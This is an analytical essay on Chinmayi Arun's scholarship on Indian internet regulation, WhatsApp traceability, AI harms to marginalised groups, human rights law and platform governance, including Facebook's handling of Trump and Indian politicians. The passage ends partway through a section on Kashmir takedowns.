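# Chinmayi Arun on AI Governance, Human Rights and the Global South

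## Arun's career and work on Indian internet policy

Chinmayi Arun is an Indian legal scholar who studies how law should deal with AI and social media companies. She is Executive Director of the Information Society Project, a centre for research on law and technology at Yale Law School. Throughout her work, she argues that the largest technology companies are transnational actors and that law and policy should treat them that way. A transnational actor is an organisation whose decisions take effect in many countries at once, so no single legislature or court has authority over all of it. A company may write its speech rules in California, hire people in a second country to apply them, and have most of its users in a third. According to her profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Arun is also concerned with the industry's effect on the political rights of "disempowered people".

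Arun taught and did policy work in India for years before she wrote her 2020 chapter on AI and the Global South and her later work on the "Silicon Valley Effect" (large technology companies' influence on AI law). She thought the very large foreign companies involved in policy disputes there needed regulating. But the government that proposed to regulate them also wanted more power over what Indians said online and more access to their data.

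### Career

Arun earned her first law degree at the National Academy of Legal Studies and Research in India, a master's at the London School of Economics, and later a second master's and a doctorate in law at Yale. She also worked at Ernst & Young and at the law firm AZB & Partners in Mumbai, according to an older biography, the Federmann Cyber Security Center's *Chinmayi Arun* page. She taught at two Indian law schools from 2010 to 2018, according to Just Security's *Chinmayi Arun* page. She introduced courses on regulatory theory and communication regulation at the West Bengal National University of Juridical Sciences. She also founded National Law University Delhi's Centre for Communication Governance, which opened in 2013.

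During these years, Arun was a consultant to the Law Commission of India, which advises on law reform, and sat on the government's advisory group for the India Internet Governance Forum. She was then a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center from 2017 to 2019. She joined the Global Network Initiative in 2018, according to its *Chinmayi Arun* page. Its members are companies, investors, academics and civil society groups, who agree on standards for handling government demands to censor content or hand over data. Arun has served on its board, at one time as an alternate member.

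Arun worked on privacy, online speech and AI as a United Nations human rights officer, a temporary appointment according to Data & Society's *Chinmayi Arun* page. She has also advised UNESCO and UN Global Pulse, the UN's data and AI initiative. In 2021 she was a fellow at Yale, where she now runs the Information Society Project.

### Intermediaries, moderation and human rights law

An intermediary is a company that carries other people's speech, such as a social network, a messaging service or an internet provider. Legislatures have to decide when such a company should be liable for what its users say. A company that is liable for everything will remove whatever looks risky, even if it is lawful, but without any liability it has little legal reason to act even against a clear threat. Most countries compromise with a safe harbour, which protects the company from liability as long as it meets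 certain conditions.

India's safe harbour is section 79 of the Information Technology Act of 2000. To qualify, a company must follow the government's "due diligence" rules and take down unlawful material once it has "actual knowledge" of it. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court read "actual knowledge" narrowly, to mean a court order or a government notice, so a user's complaint alone does not oblige a company to remove material. Section 69A separately lets the central government order online content blocked.

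Content moderation is the wider set of decisions a platform makes about removing users' posts, restricting who sees them, ranking them and promoting them. Platforms do much of this under their own terms of service rather than in response to a legal order, and a user who objects can usually complain only to the company.

International human rights law binds states. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which India joined in 1979, a state may restrict speech only by law, for one of a few listed purposes, and no further than necessary. It must also protect people from abuses by others, including companies. Companies cannot join the treaty, but the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding text that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to them. Under the Principles, companies should avoid infringing people's rights, look for and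 prevent harm their business may do, and help put right the harm they cause. No court enforces the Principles directly. This leaves a gap in protection when a state presses a company to remove lawful criticism, because only the state has a binding duty to respect rights.

### The Centre for Communication Governance

The Centre did academic research and also worked for courts and regulators. National Law University Delhi's *Centre for Communication Governance at NLU Delhi* credits it with assisting in *Shreya Singhal*, the case in which the Supreme Court struck down section 66A, which criminalised sending offensive messages online. Lawyers submitted the Centre's study of online intermediaries to the Court and referred to it extensively, though it is hard to know how much the study influenced the judges. There is better evidence of the Centre's influence in the debate over net neutrality, the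 principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, because the telecoms regulator used language from the Centre's submission in its rules on differential pricing. The Centre also helped the Law Commission run a public consultation on media law, and it has received money from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, whose drafts Arun later criticised.

Its longest inquiry in this period concerned hate speech. Arun and Nayak published a briefing paper, *Preliminary Findings on Online Hate Speech and the Law in India*, in December 2016. They noted that Indian law does not use the phrase "hate speech", although various statutes cover different kinds of speech that might be called hateful. They found that this framework had chilled legitimate expression. They gave particular attention to speech that may incite violence and to state responses other than prosecution.

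The Centre published its full report in 2018. According to Mandhani's (2018) summary, *Process Of Blocking Online Content Is Opaque*, India already had laws against hate speech, and judges had set clear standards for each of them, but the authorities did not apply the laws in line with those standards. A new offence would do little to fix this. The researchers also counted more than 164 regional internet shutdowns between January 2010 and April 2018. Officials communicated so little about the shutdowns that the researchers had to rely on news reports to work out which laws had been used.

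Two of the report's concerns have since reached the courts. Pointing to the blocking of 22 social media platforms in Kashmir in April 2017, the Centre warned that state governments might start using section 69A against entire platforms. Saxena (2026) reported in *S.69A IT Act Empowers Centre To Block Entire Intermediary Platform* that in June 2026 the Delhi High Court dismissed Telegram's challenge to a temporary block and held that section 69A allows the blocking of an entire platform, although the central government, rather than a state, had imposed that block. The Centre also found the blocking process opaque, with reasons that the public could not examine. Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) described a High Court decision that partly addressed this concern. The court held that natural justice requires users to be told about takedown orders against them, even though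 the rules do not.

### The 2018 data protection bill

In 2017 India's Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to privacy, and the following year a committee of experts drafted a data protection law. In *Three Problems with India's Draft Data Protection Bill* (October 2018), Arun called the draft "not a bad effort" for the time available but far from ready to enact.

Her first objection was to data localisation, a requirement to keep data inside the country. Companies would have had to store "at least one serving copy" of personal data in India, and the government could have declared some data "critical" and confined it to India. The only reason Arun could see for this was easier access for law enforcement. Her second objection was that the draft permitted the processing of personal data for state security and for investigating any offence, while Indian surveillance was still governed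 by stopgap safeguards that the Supreme Court had devised in 1996. Officials both ordered and reviewed surveillance, no judge had to approve an order, and nobody had to tell the person being watched. Local storage gives the police no new legal power by itself, but Arun argued that, combined with those rules, it would make detailed records of Facebook's users easy for the state to obtain.

Her third objection concerned the regulator. The central government would appoint its members for five years, a term she thought too short to build independence, and could remove them on grounds set out in the law. Members would need ten years' experience in data protection or a related field. Few people in India had that experience, so Arun expected members to move between the regulator and the companies, despite a two-year ban on taking company jobs after leaving the regulator.

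Arun was too quick to say that law enforcement was the only reason for local storage. The committee, led by the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna, did give that reason, and the problem was real, because Indian police often had to go through a slow treaty procedure to get records held in the United States. But the committee also wanted to protect Indians' data from foreign surveillance, reduce the country's dependence on undersea cables, and support a domestic AI industry. Local copies might not achieve these aims, but a critic of foreign technology companies could share them.

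Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding India's New Data Protection Law* traces the bill's later history: a government bill in 2019, a parliamentary committee's report in December 2021, the bill's withdrawal, a new draft in November 2022, and an Act in 2023. The 2022 draft dropped the local storage rule. According to *Data Bill Feedback* (2024), a submission by the Indian defence and security think tank CSDR, the government would instead name the countries to which data could be sent, using criteria it had not specified. The Act allows transfers to all countries except those the government restricts.

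Arun's other two objections still apply. *India's Data Protection Bill*, a comment by Jhalani, a lawyer at a digital rights organisation, found that the later bill gave the government broad exemptions for collecting data and did not treat surveillance as a concern. Members of the new Data Protection Board serve for two years, and Arun had thought even five too short. The local storage requirement was largely dropped. Lobbying may have mattered here, since American, British and Indian industry associations had also lobbied the minister in 2018, and much of their concern was local storage.

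In November 2025 the government issued the rules that bring the Act into force, but most companies' duties do not begin until 2027. The rules also let the government order the largest data holders to keep specified kinds of data in India, which brings back a narrower form of localisation.

### The draft intermediary rules

On 24 December 2018 the ministry published draft changes to the due diligence rules under section 79. As Kovacs (2019) explained in *Draft amendments to Intermediary Guidelines Rules raise serious concern*, the draft changed the conditions that a company had to meet to keep its safe harbour. Some news reports were less exact. They described the changes as an amendment of the Act, and Down To Earth's *India's proposed rules to curb web content to undercut digital freedom, privacy* said that intermediaries would lose their safe harbour.

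The new conditions would require companies to build automated tools to screen out unlawful content, and would let officials demand the removal of posts they considered libellous, hateful or deceptive, according to a New York Times report quoted by Newslaundry (2019). Messaging services would have to help the authorities trace a message to its first sender. The Quint, in an article otherwise hostile to the draft, acknowledged that the ministry wanted to stop misinformation and the violence that rumours might set off. There had been killings, and the ministry was under pressure to respond.

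Arun responded in January 2019 with an essay in Scroll.in, "The 'Purdah' amendment", named after the practice of secluding women behind a veil or curtain. She argued that the changes would damage free expression and privacy, "weakening Indian democracy itself". Safe harbour helps explain her concern, because a company risks losing its legal protection if it fails to remove an unlawful post but risks very little by removing a lawful one. An automated filter built under those incentives will err towards removal, and the author of a removed post may never learn that the state played a part.

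In The Markup's interview *Defending Freedom of Expression* (2021), Arun said that large technology companies "ought to be regulated", but criticized the government for directly controlling politically sensitive content instead of setting up an independent regulator. She was just as wary of relying on the companies to resist the government, since a company that defends its users one year may find it too expensive the next.

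The government issued new rules in 2021 that kept traceability and added duties on takedowns and local staff. It has amended them repeatedly, saying the changes address fake news and hate speech. Human Rights Watch (2026) disputes this. Jayshree Bajoria, its associate Asia director, said the authorities had used the rules against dissent, and the organisation described a sharp rise in censorship in 2026, including orders to block posts critical of Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

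### WhatsApp, the lynchings and traceability

The case for tracing messages came out of a series of killings in 2017 and 2018, when mobs in several Indian states attacked people rumoured to be child kidnappers. Many of the rumours were forwarded on WhatsApp. There was no official count of the deaths, but the data journalism outlet IndiaSpend counted 33 dead in 69 incidents between January 2017 and July 2018, according to the Pulitzer Center. In the summer of 2018 the ministry told WhatsApp that it could not "evade accountability and responsibility", according to the Scroll.in editorial *Killing rumour*, which added that the government could face the same charge.

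The government reasoned that if the police could find the person who started a rumour, they could make an arrest, which might deter others. WhatsApp was the obvious place to look because it had more users in India than in any other country, but the way its service works meant the police could not learn from the company who had started a rumour.

WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone scrambles each message, and only the recipient's phone has the key to unscramble it, so the company cannot read it. When somebody forwards a rumour, it looks like a new message on WhatsApp's servers, with nothing to show where the text began. To identify the first sender, the company would have to attach to each message a mark that survives forwarding, or keep a record that it could later match to a copy. Because it cannot know in advance which message the police will ask about, it would have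 to do this for every message, including those of journalists' sources and people who have done nothing wrong.

Rule 4(2) of the 2021 rules partly addresses this. It covers only large messaging services and orders connected with serious offences. Officials may not use it where a less intrusive method would work, and the company does not have to disclose what a message contains. The government's view is that the content stays encrypted and only the message's origin is revealed. WhatsApp sued in 2021, arguing that the rule is unconstitutional and would force it to break encryption. The rule limits how often the police can ask for a message's origin, but the company must still build a way to trace messages before anyone asks, and I think that is the stronger point for WhatsApp.

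Arun disputed an earlier step in the argument. In a February 2019 paper in the *Economic and Political Weekly*, summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2019), she distinguished disinformation from incitement to violence, both of which rumours on WhatsApp can cause, and argued that the rumours behind the lynchings should be treated as incitement. "Fake news" is a problem because it is false, and the natural remedies are to correct it, filter it or find its author. Incitement depends on whether the words are likely to produce violence among the people who hear them. Most false statements do not produce violence, and a true one can. Incitement also has a firmer basis in law. In *Shreya Singhal*, the Supreme Court had distinguished discussion and advocacy, which the constitution protects, from incitement, which the state may restrict.

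In the Markup interview, she applied this to traceability. She questioned the government's assumption that arresting the source of the hate speech would stop the killings. Most academic studies, she said, find that hate speech leads to violence only when people feel insecure, local leaders and authority figures tacitly approve, and a circulating story makes violence seem permitted and justified. Research on "dangerous speech", described in an interview at The Polis Project, similarly examines who is speaking, through what medium, to which audience, and whether that audience has other sources of information. If this is right, an arrest in a distant city would not change the conditions in the village that allow rumours to lead to violence.

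This is a good argument against treating traceability as a solution, but it is weaker against the claim that traceability would help. A government could accept everything Arun says about social conditions and still want to know who started a rumour that ended in a killing. The word "incitement" may even strengthen the government's case, because incitement is a crime and the police have to identify suspects. Opponents of the rule then have to argue that an occasional lead, often to somebody who passed on a story in good faith, doesn't justify weakening every user's privacy. Police can also investigate a lynching by starting with the people who were there.

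No court has settled the matter. In *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To-End Encryption?*, Naregal (2026) noted in August 2026 that WhatsApp's challenge to Rule 4(2) had been pending in the Delhi High Court since 2021. Naregal looked for guidance to *Podchasov v. Russia*, a 2024 case in which the European Court of Human Rights found that a Russian demand to decrypt Telegram messages violated the right to private life. The ruling does not bind India, though an Indian judge may find it persuasive.

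WhatsApp was still fighting the traceability rule in December 2026, when a second dispute became public. *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rules, Gets December 31 Ultimatum* (2026), a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, revealed that the company had privately resisted an order to make the app stop working when a user removes the phone's SIM card, and that the government had given it until 31 December to comply. Indians must show identification to buy a SIM card, so the measure would tie each of WhatsApp's more than 500 million Indian accounts more closely to a named person, though it would not show where any message began.

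## AI's harms in the Global South and the human rights response

Arun's book chapter *AI and the Global South* (2019) is about people in many countries who have little control over the AI systems that affect them. She argues that AI exposes them to discrimination, exclusion and bad design. The damage can be worse for people without access to human rights law or to institutions that could put things right. Arun finished the chapter in June 2019, and it appeared in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020), edited by Markus Dubber, Frank Pasquale and Sunit Das.

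### Plural "Souths"

"Global South" once meant much the same as "Third World", referring to countries with a colonial past and similar development goals. Arun follows scholars who have widened the term to cover marginal and disenfranchised populations, so she writes of "Souths" in the plural. Heath's (2020) *AI and the Global South*, a summary of Arun's chapter for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, explains that the wider term includes refugees in Europe but not the elites of India, Mexico and China.

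Arun leaves elites out of her definition of the Global South because they often care more about protecting markets than citizens. Defining the South by country would hide this. An Indian official who runs an identity database and a labourer whose fingerprints it cannot read would both count as "the South", and the official would speak for both at an international meeting.

### Designing for another climate

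The chapter opens with the Indian architect Charles Correa, who gave a lecture called *A Place in the Sun* in London in midwinter. Correa joked that the title should have been "a place in the shade", since shade is the main purpose of shelter in India. A building that lets in the sun and holds its heat is pleasant in London but miserable in Delhi, however well it is built.

Arun thinks the same is true of AI, and that designers should start with the needs, history, culture and economy of the society that will use a system. VentureBeat's *Building AI for the Global South* quotes the 2019 draft, where Arun wrote more bluntly that if privileged white men design the technology and its business models, the result for the South will be "at best an uneasy fit" and at worst will amplify existing oppression.

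VentureBeat also described a study, led by Google's Nithya Sambasivan, that shows more clearly what a bad fit looks like. The researchers interviewed 36 activists, lawyers and others who work with marginalised communities in India. They found that models often fit people with rich digital records, usually middle-class men, and that people had few ways to question an AI system's results. Western fairness methods may also miss local hierarchies such as caste.

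The comparison is limited because people who share Delhi's summer do not all share the same interests. A designer who knows the country well may still build something that serves the government at the expense of the poor. Indians designed the country's identity database, which is one of Arun's own cases.

### Four cases

**Facebook in Myanmar.** Facebook designed its service in California and ran it in Myanmar, where it also offered Free Basics, which gave people free access to a few websites on their phones. Heath reports that Arun treats this as "North-to-South" exploitation, in which technology exported from the North does harm in the South. The victims were the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, more than 700,000 of whom fled to Bangladesh after the army began a campaign of killing and arson in August 2017. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been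 useful to people spreading hatred, in a country where most users thought of it as the internet.

Facebook's software ranked the posts that people saw, and the company had too few reviewers who could read Burmese to catch the dangerous ones. Nobody knows how much of the violence against the Rohingya would have happened anyway, since the army had its own plans and soldiers. It is clearer that the Rohingya had no remedy, since they could not ask their own state for protection from its army and the company was on another continent.

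Aadhaar is an Indian government database that links a 12-digit number to a person's fingerprints and iris scans. Arun presents it as exploitation by a local elite, with the software billionaire Nandan Nilekani as the central figure. Nilekani chaired the government authority that built it. The money was public, although Heath's summary says that Nilekani helped fund it. The people harmed include undocumented migrant workers, whom officials could watch and deport, and people whom the system shut out of welfare.

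Singh (2024), in *Ordinary Ethics of Governing AI*, describes how Yogita tried to register her marriage in 2015 without an Aadhaar number. The officials agreed that she was married but said the computer would not let them record it. The law did not require the number, and Yogita needed an official with the power to overrule the form. Even after she brought in a lawyer, it took months before somebody got round the problem by typing dots in place of the digits.

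Engineers might object that a database is not AI. Singh replies that the distinction hardly matters to the people who have to deal with these systems. That fairly describes their experience, but a legislature cannot ignore the distinction, because a law on AI has to define what it covers.

European governments and humanitarian agencies collect biometric data from asylum seekers and use facial recognition on them. According to Heath, Arun worries that this can take away refugees' control over their lives and leave them more vulnerable, even when the agency means well. People who need food or asylum can hardly refuse a scan. Refugees in Europe who have no lawyer and no secure right to stay get little help from the region's human rights courts, though these are among the strongest in the world.

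Singh describes a related case in Kenya, where the UN refugee agency began taking refugees' fingerprints in the late 2000s and later shared the records with the government. Kenyans who lived near the camps had often gone in for food, schooling or medical care, and the agency registered many of their children. About 40,000 people in the database are Kenyan citizens. When they grew up and applied for national identity cards, the government turned them down because their fingerprints were in the refugee database, and the law had no procedure for correcting this. Some of them sued the government and got their cards. UN agencies have immunity in national courts, so suing the refugee agency would have been much harder.

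**Surveillance exports.** Chinese companies designed and sold surveillance systems to Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, whose governments could use them to control the population. Journalists and political opponents are most at risk. They would have to seek a remedy from courts in the same state that is watching them, and China has little reason to restrain the sellers. Companies outside China also supply surveillance tools. In 2014 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced attacks on Ethiopian journalists abroad to spyware made by an Italian company, Hacking Team.

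Arun argues that Southern countries have fewer institutions to protect marginalised people, and another of Singh's examples gives this some support. From 2016, Australia's "Robodebt" system sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Many of the notices were wrong because the system estimated irregular incomes with a crude formula. A class action won 443,000 people refunds and debt cancellations worth 1.8 billion Australian dollars. Only some of the Kenyans won in court, after years without the document they needed for almost everything. Robodebt also supports Arun's wider definition of the Global South, since its victims were poor people in a rich country.

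### Critics of the term

Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025), in *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, studied how AI ethics scholars and practitioners use the term "Global South". They interviewed 20 of them, all English speakers and most highly educated, and read what the interviewees had published online. Eighteen had used the term, but only two of them in openly critical ways. Many felt they had to use it to get published or funded in the United States.

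The interviewees described four problems with the term "Global South". It lumps together countries with very different power and technology. People use it as a polite word for "underdeveloped", as though Africa had no AI research or regulation of its own. It also implies that people in these countries do not understand technology. A Brazilian participant recalled that after police use of facial recognition led to unlawful arrests at a New Year celebration in Copacabana, the press blamed Brazilians for using the system badly. Finally, the term suggests that technology and influence flow only from rich countries to poor ones.

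Arun's definition avoids the last of these most clearly, because Aadhaar came from inside India and the surveillance systems from China. It also does well on the charge of illiteracy, since she blames the system's design and the power of whoever runs it, not the user. She does less well on underdevelopment. She defines the South by oppression rather than by a lack of technology, but still describes Southern countries largely by the institutions they lack.

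The first problem is the hardest for Arun. Her definition of the Global South separates India's rulers from India's poor, which a definition by country cannot do. But it also puts an Indian labourer, a Syrian refugee in Greece and an Ethiopian journalist in one category, though they need different things from the law. Radiya-Dixit and Christin cite Arun favourably for showing different models of exploitation, but in their policy brief *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy* (2025), they recommend naming the particular region or community instead of using the term.

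Arun's examples also rely on two different definitions of "South", a problem that none of the four covers. She calls China's exports "South-South exploitation", which makes sense only if "South" has its older meaning of a group of countries. On her wider definition, which the refugee case needs, a Chinese surveillance company does not belong to the South. A South African participant in the interviews made a similar point about the two countries: "their Global South and our Global South is not the same".

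A looser boundary makes it harder to say who belongs to the Global South. The foreign policy scholar C. Raja Mohan complains that the term has "fluid boundaries and vague criteria for inclusion" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2024). He was objecting to its use for a bloc of states, but his complaint applies even more to a South that can be anywhere. And if the South simply means oppressed people, saying that AI oppresses the South tells us little. Arun's argument does not depend on that statement, because evidence could support or refute her claim about missing remedies.

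Arun has since stopped using the term "Global South". According to CITAP's *AI governance for the majority world*, a report on a panel at an American research centre in early 2023, she said the term mirrors the inequality of world maps that make colonising countries look larger and more important. The panel preferred "Majority World". Radiya-Dixit and Christin doubt that this will help for long, since a new name can pick up the stereotypes of the old one.

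### Human rights law as a minimum

Arun's remedy starts with international human rights law, which she calls "a standard and a threshold" for debates about innovation. A threshold is a minimum that every system must meet, whatever its other benefits. If a welfare system saves money by refusing people food they are entitled to, the savings do not excuse the refusal. Companies, by contrast, write their own ethics principles and can change them.

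She then considers a duty on governments and companies to carry out human rights impact assessments and public consultations, both when they design and deploy a new system and when they take an existing one into a new market. The duty to assess new markets matters for Myanmar, where Facebook offered a service it had already built. An assessor would have asked how many reviewers could read Burmese. Facebook did commission an assessment of its role there, but published it in November 2018, more than a year after the Rohingya began to flee.

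Arun also wants designers to work with the people a system will affect. This goes further than consultation, in which officials may listen and then build what they had already planned. In the 2023 panel, she added that an AI risk assessment should look at which groups hold power and which cannot get it.

These measures work best against harm that nobody intended. A government that buys cameras to follow its opponents already knows whom they will hurt, and it will not consult those people honestly. Arun recognises part of this difficulty. She thinks marginalised people's rights cannot be secure where citizens and civil society have little room to engage with government and industry. Ethiopia and Zimbabwe fit that description quite well, so her remedy would have to begin with something else there, such as export controls.

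Assessors are also in short supply. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) finds that independent assessment of AI lags behind its deployment in Africa, Latin America, South Asia and Southeast Asia. The paper defines an audit as an independent assessment of a specific system with documented findings. It draws on six of its authors' own projects. Only three meet this definition, and two of those remain unreleased.

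### Aadhaar under a human rights assessment

Aadhaar shows how the remedy might work. Collecting fingerprints and iris scans interferes with privacy. If a family loses its subsidised grain because a scan fails, this also affects the rights to food and social security, which India accepted in 1979 when it joined the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Scans may fail more often for old people and manual workers, whose fingerprints wear down, which raises a question of equality. Anyone the system wrongly turns away has a right to an effective remedy.

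An assessor would probably start at the ration shop and ask how often scans fail, for whom, and whether the shopkeeper can hand over the grain anyway. In 2018 the head of the Aadhaar authority told the Supreme Court that authentication for government services succeeded 88% of the time. But the figure does not show how many failed attempts worked on a second try or how many people went home without food.

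Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied a randomised introduction of biometric checks in a food programme with 15 million beneficiaries in the Indian state of Jharkhand. The checks alone did not reduce the amount of food lost to corruption, and they cut benefits by 10% for people who had not previously registered an ID. When the government later used data from the checks to decide how much grain to send, corruption fell sharply, but legitimate beneficiaries also received less. On Arun's approach, a government could not justify these people's losses simply by pointing to the fall in corruption. It would have to give people another way to collect their food.

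The assessor would also ask whether a less intrusive form of identification would work as well, and whether the police or immigration officials can see the records. Singh suggests also checking whether the service demands more data than it needs, and whether people can opt out without losing access to it.

The human rights response is weakest in enforcement. India began enrolling people in Aadhaar in 2010, six years before Parliament passed a law on it, and no law required the government to publish a human rights assessment first. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld the system's use for welfare by four votes to one. The majority stopped private companies from demanding the Aadhaar number under the Act, but accepted the government's assurance that people could prove their identity in other ways when a scan failed. Until an amendment in 2019, only the Aadhaar authority could bring a criminal complaint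 under the Act, so victims could not start a case against the people running the system. The UN Human Rights Committee can criticise India's record, but it cannot hear complaints from individuals because India has not accepted the procedure for them.

### Is human rights law too general?

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek raises a different objection in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021). Human rights law developed to restrain states, and its rules are general. A platform can't determine which of a million disputed posts to remove from a principle such as "no further than necessary", and two careful reviewers could apply it to the same post and disagree. Douek also worries that companies will use the language of human rights to make their decisions look more legitimate while deciding much as before.

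Part of this is clearly right, because the UN Guiding Principles leave companies a lot of discretion, and a company can cite them to support very different rules. Defenders of human rights law reply that constitutional rights are also general, and that courts made them more precise by deciding cases and giving reasons. The strength of this reply depends on who decides the cases, since a company judging its own conduct will not produce the same kind of law as an independent court.

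Arun has a better answer, because Douek's objection is about content moderation, and only one of Arun's four cases, Myanmar, is mainly about a platform's speech rules. States run Aadhaar and the surveillance systems and collect much of the refugees' data, so human rights law binds them directly. Even in Myanmar, the law was clearer than the objection suggests. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit incitement to racial or religious violence. Facebook's own rules also banned hate speech, but the company did not have the staff to find and remove it. In all four cases, the bigger problem was that nobody could enforce the rules in time.

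A Nigerian participant interviewed for Radiya-Dixit and Christin's study called privacy and data protection an agenda that the North had pushed on the South, and said that people there might care about their family's and neighbours' privacy as well as their own. This suggests an objection that Douek does not make. Human rights law protects family life, but on a standard consent form, one person agrees only to the use of their own data. Arun's demand for design in context would help, provided that the people consulted can change the standard and not just the wording of the form.

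### The Council of Europe's convention

When Arun wrote the chapter, no treaty dealt specifically with AI and human rights. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened one for signature, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It requires states to assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to provide remedies. States must also consider, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights a system may affect, which is close to what Arun proposed.

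The convention is much weaker on companies. It applies in full to public authorities and to private companies that act on their behalf. For all other private activity, a state must "address" the risks, but it can either apply the convention's own duties to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it has to declare which. A contractor running a welfare database for a government would therefore fall under the full rules, while a social network might face lighter ones. States also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. A government could easily describe surveillance of its opponents as protecting national security.

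The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification counts only towards the five. Albania signed a month later, bringing the number of signatories to 21, according to a second Council of Europe notice (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, which includes Albania's signature, still gave no date for the convention to enter into force for the EU.

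India, China and Ethiopia are not among the convention's signatories in the Dutch list. Countries outside the Council of Europe can join, and Canada and Japan have signed. But a country that took no part in the negotiations, such as India, needs an invitation, which the Council can issue only once the convention is in force.

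## How platforms deal with different governments and publics

The Council of Europe's convention largely leaves each state to decide how to deal with a social network, but some states can get far more from a company than others. Arun had already examined these differences in *Facebook's Faces*, a 2022 essay for the Harvard Law Review Forum. She built on earlier accounts of how platforms, states and users deal with one another by subdividing each of the three.

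### Strong states, ignored publics and divided companies

In a well-known account, the legal scholar Jack Balkin describes speech regulation as a triangle of states, platforms and speakers. In the older picture of free speech, a state regulates speakers directly. Balkin added platforms because a state can press a company to silence a speaker, and a company can also do so under its own rules. The triangle explains why a government might pressure one company rather than prosecute a thousand users, but not why the company complies with one government and ignores another.

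According to the abstract of the Social Science Research Council's *Facebook's Faces*, Arun's model accounts for differences among states, the "varying influence of different publics" and tensions within companies. A government's influence depends partly on what it can do to the company. India has more Facebook users than any other country, and it blocked Facebook's Free Basics service in 2016 and banned TikTok in 2020. A small, poor country has much less to threaten the company with. Publics also have unequal influence. A professor whom Facebook invites to a private consultation can speak to the people who write its rules, while somebody who reports a post in a minority language probably has no such access.

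Facebook is also divided internally. *Facebook’s Faces* (2024), CUHK's notice for a talk Arun gave in Hong Kong, describes "multiple parallel regulatory conversations", in which teams with different goals deal with different ministries, scholars and civil society groups. A minister may therefore report that Facebook has agreed to something when only one team has.

*Integrity or Influence?*, a Harvard case study that draws on leaked company documents, describes a dispute of this kind. T. Raja Singh, a politician from India's ruling party, had said on Facebook that Rohingya Muslims should be shot. In March 2020 the company's moderation teams concluded that he had broken its hate speech rules and recommended a permanent ban. Ankhi Das, Facebook's top public policy executive in India, opposed the ban, and Singh stayed on the platform. The Wall Street Journal reported the dispute in August. Employees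 then challenged their leaders on an internal message board. One asked why the decision had taken more than six months when India's competition regulator had needed only two months to approve Facebook's investment in the telecoms company Jio. Facebook banned Singh in September, and Das resigned in October.

Facebook had just invested $5.7 billion in Jio, so money is the simplest explanation. It may account for the delay, but not for the moderators' recommendation, the leaks or the reversal, which Arun's model explains better. The model also draws attention to who got the decision changed. Civil rights groups wrote that posts on Facebook had been spurring riots in India since at least 2013, yet the company banned Singh only after an American newspaper reported the story. An internal document grouped India with Myanmar, Ethiopia, Syria and Yemen as countries at "severe risk" or worse of societal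 violence, and listed a shortage of reviewers and of software for local languages. So India's government could be powerful while many of its citizens had little protection.

A model with this many states, publics and teams can explain almost any outcome after the event. It is more useful for raising questions about which team made a decision, whom that team had been talking to, and what those people could do to the company. Outsiders can rarely answer these questions without leaked information.

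### Trump's suspension

Facebook suspended Donald Trump's account for 24 hours in January 2021, after two posts during the attack on the US Capitol, and then suspended it indefinitely. On 21 January, the day after Joe Biden took office, the company referred the case to its Oversight Board, a body of outside experts it had set up to review some of its moderation decisions. According to New America's *Meta’s Mandate-Free Governance*, the Board's bylaws did not let Trump appeal the suspension, so the case reached the Board only because Facebook referred it.

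In May the Board upheld the suspension but rejected the indefinite penalty, which had no basis in any published rule, and gave Facebook six months to choose a proper one. Arun's *Facebook Oversight Board’s Decision on Trump Ban in a Global Context*, published in Just Security, focused on how little of the decision bound the company. The Board said that a head of state's words carry a greater risk of inciting violence and that Facebook should judge them by human rights norms, but only in policy advice that Facebook could ignore. A minority of members had wanted human rights criteria in the binding part. Without binding criteria, Arun wrote, Facebook could adopt a clear process that still failed to protect the targets of incitement, and the Board might have to wait for another case before it could object.

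Facebook also refused to answer the Board's questions about whether political officeholders had contacted it about Trump's accounts, how its newsfeed had affected the visibility of his posts, and how it had handled the suspension of other political figures. An outsider would need these facts to apply Arun's model. The Board could see that the company had treated Trump arbitrarily, but not whether it had treated him differently from leaders elsewhere.

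Facebook disclosed that Trump's account came under "cross-check", an internal system that gave some high-profile accounts an extra review. Moderators had flagged twenty of Trump's posts as violations, but all of them stayed up. Facebook told the Board that cross-check was no more permissive than its ordinary process, which Arun doubted with good reason. In October 2021, after the Wall Street Journal had published leaked documents about the system, the Board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about it.

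Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that autumn, set the penalty at two years. In January 2023 it announced that the risk had "sufficiently receded" and that Trump could return, according to Stanford Law School's *Meta Reinstates Trump's Accounts*. Two years later, as Trump began a second term, Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech, ended its American fact-checking programme and paid $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension. Meta said it changed the rules because its moderation had become too restrictive. But Trump's power over the company had also grown a great deal, though his posts of January 2021 had not changed. Arun's model accounts for this change in power, which the triangle leaves out.

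### Two ways to remove a post about Kashmir

Most governments cannot get what they want from a company through fear alone, so they have to ask for it. Suppose a user in Kashmir, the disputed region whose autonomy India revoked in 2019, posts a call for self-determination. In her 2021 interview with The Markup, Arun described two ways the post might disappear.

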